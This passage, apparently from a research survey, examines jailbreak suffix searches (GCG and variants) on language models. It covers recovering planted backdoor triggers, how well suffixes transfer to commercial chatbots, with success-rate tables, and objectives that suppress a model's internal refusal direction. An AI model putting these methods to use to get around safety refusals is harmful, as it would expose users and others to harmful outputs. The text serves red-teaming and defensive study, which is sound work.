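A developer who wants to know whether a model can ever write a particular harmful string doesn't need to recover the planted phrase. Any prompt that produces the string is enough, and the winning searches found one almost every time. Finding such a prompt doesn't show that anyone planted the string. But if the search needs far fewer steps on the altered model than on the original, someone has probably trained the altered model towards that output.

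Recovering the planted phrases matters when the developer wants to remove the behaviour or predict when users will set it off. Suppose a search finds 20 other prompts that produce a hidden string, and the developer trains the model to ignore them. All ten planted phrases might still work. If a second search then failed, that would be weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, since the training could have blocked the kinds of prompts this search tends to find without affecting the planted phrases.

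Declaring a model free of hidden behaviours is harder still, because the tester usually doesn't know what to look for. Straznickas and colleagues list what the participants had that a real defender would lack: the exact harmful outputs, some of the triggers, and the weights of the model before the tampering. Without the outputs, a search has no target string and so no loss to minimise. The tester has to guess the behaviours first, and a failed search is evidence only about those guesses. Even with perfect guesses, a search could miss some hidden behaviours, because cryptographic backdoors give it no signal to follow. Maloyan and colleagues suspect that the organisers made the challenge easier than it could have been.

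Detecting tampering in a model is probably easier than recovering the trigger, as Straznickas and colleagues point out. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, supports this. Participants in the programme had to tell tampered models from clean ones, and methods that reconstruct a possible trigger performed acceptably in more than half the rounds. In a 2024 round on language models, two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00, meaning their scores ranked every tampered model above every clean one. A reconstructed trigger can reveal tampering without matching the planted one, provided that the method finds no equally effective trigger in clean models. The report adds that these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the 2023 challenge.

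*ToxScreen* (2026) provides more optimistic evidence, concluding that a defender with realistic access can recover backdoor triggers. It also found that planting a backdoor changed the models in unexpected ways, including their answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so tampering may leave traces that a defender can find without the trigger. These results need not contradict those of the challenge, where each model had 1,000 triggers and the organisers had trained it to resist searches. *ToxScreen* leaves open whether recovery works for triggers that a few tokens can't describe, such as a model's awareness of the situation it is in. A search over short suffixes may fail to reproduce such a situation, in which case its failure would not be evidence that the behaviour is absent.

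## Transfer of suffixes between models

In most of the experiments so far, the search ran on the model that the tester wanted to elicit. Developers of commercial chatbots usually keep the weights private, so a tester can't run GCG on those models. But a suffix found on an open model sometimes also works on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Transfer might mean that working suffixes are common, or that different models refuse in similar ways.

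### Commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that lowered the loss on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, simultaneously over 25 harmful requests. Two runs with different random seeds produced two suffixes. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes with 388 new requests on five commercial models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. All five are now several generations old. The table gives success rates in percent.

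| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to open the reply compliantly | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
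| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. This raises the rate even if no suffix gets better, just as extra draws do in blind sampling. If the suffixes succeeded independently on GPT-4, the three suffix rows would give $1-0.655\times0.709\times0.758$, or about 65%, even without the weaker Vicuna suffix. The measured rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. The extra tries still added 12 points to the best single suffix's rate.

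PaLM-2's replies were random, so Zou and colleagues checked eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The 31.7% for a single suffix could therefore reflect as few as one harmful reply in 25. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an attacker with several attempts would get an answer, but it overstates how reliably any one suffix works.

Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, the success rate on commercial models rose over the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss fell quickly. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. The search had apparently started to exploit details of the Vicuna and Guanaco models that the commercial models didn't share.

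### Later models and other searches

GCG can't easily combine models with different vocabularies, because each gradient entry refers to a token that the other model may not have. Nurlanov and colleagues avoided this problem with their random search, which needs only the loss. Each model splits the candidate suffix into its own tokens, and the search minimises a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_j(\text{Tokenize}_j(x)),$$

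giving more weight to models on which the suffix doesn't work yet. They tried up to 20 suffixes per request on three commercial models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one worked, for four of the nine sets of source models they tested.

| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
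| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

The paper's main results, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini, are the best rates for each target and come from different sets of source models. An attacker who couldn't test the sets in advance would have to choose one. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the test used only 41 requests. The rise from 12.2% to 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo would then amount to four more requests, which chance could easily explain. The gains on Gemini are much larger. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that searching on models with different vocabularies drives transfer, but the evidence is good on Gemini and weak on GPT-4 Turbo.

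Suffix length also affected transfer. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens did best on Llama 2, the model used in the search, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Longer suffixes give the search more freedom to fit peculiarities of the source model. Such overfitting probably also made transfer fall late in the 2023 run.

Huang and colleagues optimised suffixes only on Llama 3, then tested them on newer commercial models. For the first four rows of the table, they chose the suffix that did best on one list of 50 requests and applied it to 50 others. The modified objective adds a term that weakens internal activity associated with refusal. A dash means they did not report a figure.

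| Suffix from Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix | 20 | 0 | 2 | – |
| GCG with the modified objective, one suffix | 86 | 30 | 22 | – |
| Search from a handwritten template, one suffix | 72 | 14 | 56 | 28 |
| Handwritten template and modified objective, one suffix | 90 | 52 | 76 | 66 |
| GCG, any of 50 suffixes | 70 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Handwritten template and modified objective, any of 50 | 96 | – | 86 | 78 |

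Only the GCG rows measure a search that starts from meaningless text. The higher rates on GPT-4o and o3-mini are due in large part to a template that a person wrote, since the template reached 56% on GPT-4o even with the ordinary objective. Trying 50 GCG suffixes instead of one raised success on GPT-3.5 from 20% to 70% but left it at one request out of 50 on GPT-4o.

The modified objective, with the same search and the same source model, Llama 3, raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 22%. A tester who had tried only the GCG suffixes would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost immune to suffixes from Llama 3. Failed transfer, like a failed direct search, is therefore weak evidence that the target has no working suffixes.

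The newest models tested in these experiments, o3-mini and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, date from early 2025. None of these transfer studies tested a model released in 2026, so the figures can't be carried over to current systems.

### Models that resist transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer on 13 open models and found it unreliable. They repeated the searches on Zou and colleagues' combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, with three suffixes for each combination. They drew their requests from a more varied subset of AdvBench, since 25 requests on the original list contain the word "bomb". They used a trained classifier to judge the replies and reported the average increase in harmful replies compared with requests without a suffix.

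Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On average, suffixes did not raise attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B, all of which had been through preference training. Models trained only to imitate example replies were much easier to attack, both directly and by transfer, with exceptions such as OpenChat-3.5-7B, where transfer sometimes failed.

Meade and colleagues then searched on the preference-trained models themselves. The suffixes they found didn't transfer consistently to other models, and failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many hardly worked on the model they were found on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average rise was only four points, and two of the three suffixes had no effect on any request after 24 hours of searching. Suffixes that fail on their source model provide little evidence about whether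 working suffixes overlap between models, so the poor transfer is partly due to the search not finding effective suffixes.

These findings seem to conflict with the 2023 rates, but Meade and colleagues describe them as "not contradictory". They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. Three differences account for much of the gap:

- They tested more preference-trained open models, where transfer is worst.
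- They averaged over suffixes. If three suffixes work on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, the average is 20%, while counting any success gives 60%.
- They used a trained classifier instead of a check for refusal phrases, and subtracted the success rate of the plain request.

The 2023 experiment showed that a handful of suffixes, tried together, could elicit many replies from some commercial models. Meade and colleagues showed that most runs of the search don't produce a suffix that works on most models. They say they aren't claiming that no transferable suffixes exist for preference-trained models, and Huang and colleagues' later result on GPT-4o suggests they were right to be cautious.

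### Imitation and shared training data

Zou and colleagues' main explanation for the transfer is that Vicuna is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer especially well between a model and its imitation. This explanation fits the high combined success rate on GPT-3.5. It fits less well with the results for the better Vicuna suffix, which worked on GPT-4 as often as on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 also complied more often with requests without a suffix.

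Zou and colleagues proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether transfer to those models improves. In a related result, suffixes they optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had a higher average success rate across a set of commercial models than suffixes from other sources. The explanation predicts better transfer to Claude, but an average over several models doesn't show whether that happened.

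A model trained to imitate another can also learn its refusals without learning its resistance to suffixes. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five lists of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests, and the original to 0.0%. GCG reached a high success rate on the copy within its first few steps, but made much slower progress on the original. A suffix that works on an imitation therefore may not work on the model it imitates.

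Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between models trained on similar text. That could help explain why suffixes worked on Claude 1 and PaLM-2, even though their developers presumably trained them quite differently from Vicuna.

### A direction that controls refusal

Another explanation is that models represent refusal internally in similar ways. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or activation vector, for every token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in these vectors that strongly affects whether a chat model refuses. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define it as the difference between two averages:

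$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}^{(i)}_{\text{harm}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}^{(j)}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mathbf{a}^{(j)}_{\text{harmless}}$ are the activation vectors at the last token of the $i$-th harmful prompt and the $j$-th harmless prompt. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

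Ball and colleagues used the direction to measure three properties that might predict whether a suffix works on a new request:

- The refusal connectivity of a request is how far its activations point along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- The suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

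If the invented model that refuses to write false statements about astronomy has activation vectors of only two numbers, and refused requests average (4, 1) while ordinary requests average (1, 1), then the refusal direction is (3, 0). The request to write "The Moon orbits Mars." produces the activations (4, 2), so its refusal connectivity is $4\times3+2\times0=12$. Adding a suffix changes the activations to (1.5, 3) and lowers the refusal connectivity to 4.5. The suffix push is $12-4.5=7.5$, and the orthogonal shift is $3-2=1$.

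One study ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for each of four open models, then tried all 10,000 suffixes from each model on the other requests to the same model. Suffix push, which measures how far a suffix moves the model's activations away from the refusal direction, strongly predicted success on every model. With the other properties at their average values, a one standard deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B, 32 on Vicuna-13B, 37 on Llama-2-7B and 2.9 on Llama-3.2-1B. On three of the four models, suffixes succeeded less often on requests with higher refusal connectivity, meaning requests that activate the refusal direction more strongly without a suffix. On Vicuna, this effect was larger than that of push. Orthogonal shift, the change a suffix causes in directions unrelated to refusal, had a smaller effect, which was positive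 on two models and negative on two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues also ran a smaller test of transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. Push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to show any pattern.

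One would expect this asymmetry if both models refuse in a similar way but Llama 3.2 refuses more strongly. A suffix that overcomes the stronger refusal would also overcome the weaker one, but the reverse often wouldn't hold. The asymmetry could also arise if Qwen were so easy to elicit that almost any odd string worked.

The correlations don't show that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward push. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful suffix-request pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the share from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Both gains are modest, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes them look larger than they are.

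Huang and colleagues obtained a much larger effect with a related change. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid q\,\|\,x)+\beta\sum_{h}(\hat{r}^{\top}h)^2,$$

where $q$ is the request, $x$ the suffix, $y$ the target reply, $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction and $h$ an activation vector at the last input token. The sum runs over the model's layers. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the search gives to weakening refusal compared with producing the target reply. GCG suffixes from Llama 3 had worked on 12% of requests to Vicuna and 8% to one version of Mistral-7B, another open model. With this objective, the rates rose to 82% and 90%. Transfer to Llama 2 rose only from 0% to 8%. The refusal direction came from Llama 3 alone, so suffixes that suppress refusal on Llama 3 usually also suppress it on Vicuna and Mistral.

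*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models share such a direction. The experiment mapped one model's refusal direction into another model's activations and removed it there. On three pairs of models, tested both ways, this raised the success rate of attacks about as much as removing the second model's own direction, while removing a random direction did not. From Mamba, which lacks a transformer's attention layers, to Mistral, the success rate was 60.0% with the mapped direction and 27.0% with the random one. Refusal therefore seems to work similarly even in models with different architectures. But the experiment edited activations directly, while a suffix can change them only through tokens, so two models could share a refusal direction and still respond differently to the same suffix.

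### Objectives that are too specific

A suffix may also transfer badly because the search target is too specific. If the source model would naturally comply in words other than GCG's fixed opening, some of the search goes into making it use that exact wording, which does nothing to weaken refusal in another model. This would explain why transfer fell late in the 2023 run and why short suffixes, which have less room to fit such details, transfer better.

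Huang and colleagues tested part of this idea by replacing the fixed opening with text that Llama 3 wrote after they had suppressed its refusal direction. On Llama 3, the new opening accounted for only the last eight points of the rise from 2% to 58%, and most of the improvement came from the term that weakens refusal. The fixed wording probably does some harm, but the lack of direct pressure against refusal seems to matter far more, at least on this model.

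### What overlap implies about density

Transfer shows that the sets of working suffixes for two models overlap. Suppose that a share $\rho_A$ of all suffixes works on model A, a share $\rho_B$ on model B, and a share $\rho_{AB}$ on both. A suffix drawn at random from those that work on A then works on B with probability

$$\frac{\rho_{AB}}{\rho_A}.$$

If the suffixes that work on one model were unrelated to those that work on the other, the transfer rate would equal $\rho_B$, the fraction of all suffixes that work on the second model. The better Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, which refused 92% of the plain requests. If the sets were unrelated, about a third of all suffixes would have to work on GPT-4 to give that rate. GCG doesn't draw at random from the working suffixes, so the comparison is rough, but density alone is very unlikely to explain the transfer.

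The transfer rate can also be high when the density of working suffixes is extremely low. If two models are copies of the earlier invented model with a hash as its trigger, every suffix that works on one works on the other, yet only about one in $10^{77}$ suffixes works at all. Conversely, if half of all suffixes worked on one model and only the other half worked on another, solutions would be abundant but none would transfer.

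Separating density from overlap requires measuring, as a control, how often random strings of the same length succeed on the target model. Zou and colleagues compared their suffixes with the plain request and with a plain instruction, and Meade and colleagues subtracted the plain request's rate. Neither comparison shows how often random strings would have worked. This could matter on an easily elicited model, since Vega and colleagues found that random strings alone produced some successes.

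Evidence from models that are harder to attack suggests that working suffixes are rare. In Ball and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2, only about 1.4% of suffix and request pairs worked, even though GCG had optimised every suffix. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of optimised suffixes worked across many requests and models. Random suffixes would presumably do worse.

Short suffixes that transfer set a lower bound on the density of working suffixes, but a very low one. Suppose a five-token suffix works whatever 15 tokens come before it. Then at least $10^{67}$ suffixes of 20 tokens work, which is only about one in $10^{22}$. Blind sampling has no realistic chance of finding one, so a high transfer rate for short suffixes doesn't mean a tester could skip the search.

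Transfer reduces the work needed to elicit behaviour from a model whose weights are private. By the published settings, the three searches behind the 2023 results used at most about 51 million runs through small open models, or 132,000 for each of the 388 test requests. The tester then needed to send GPT-4 only four prompts per request. If the budget $b$ in the success curve $S_A(b)$ counts only evaluations on the target model, it leaves out much of the computation, which happens on a related model. The reduction mostly disappears for a target that resists transfer, such as Llama 2 or GPT-4o with ordinary GCG suffixes.

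The results fit best with the view that refusal works alike in many models and is fairly easy to switch off. If a model's decision to refuse depends largely on one direction, a search only has to move the activations far enough along it, and many unrelated strings might do so. That supports the easy-target explanation of GCG's success on refused requests. If this view is right, a suffix that makes one model write an exact sentence from a company email should transfer much less often, because there is no refusal to switch off. These studies didn't test that prediction, because they all used requests that models are trained to refuse.
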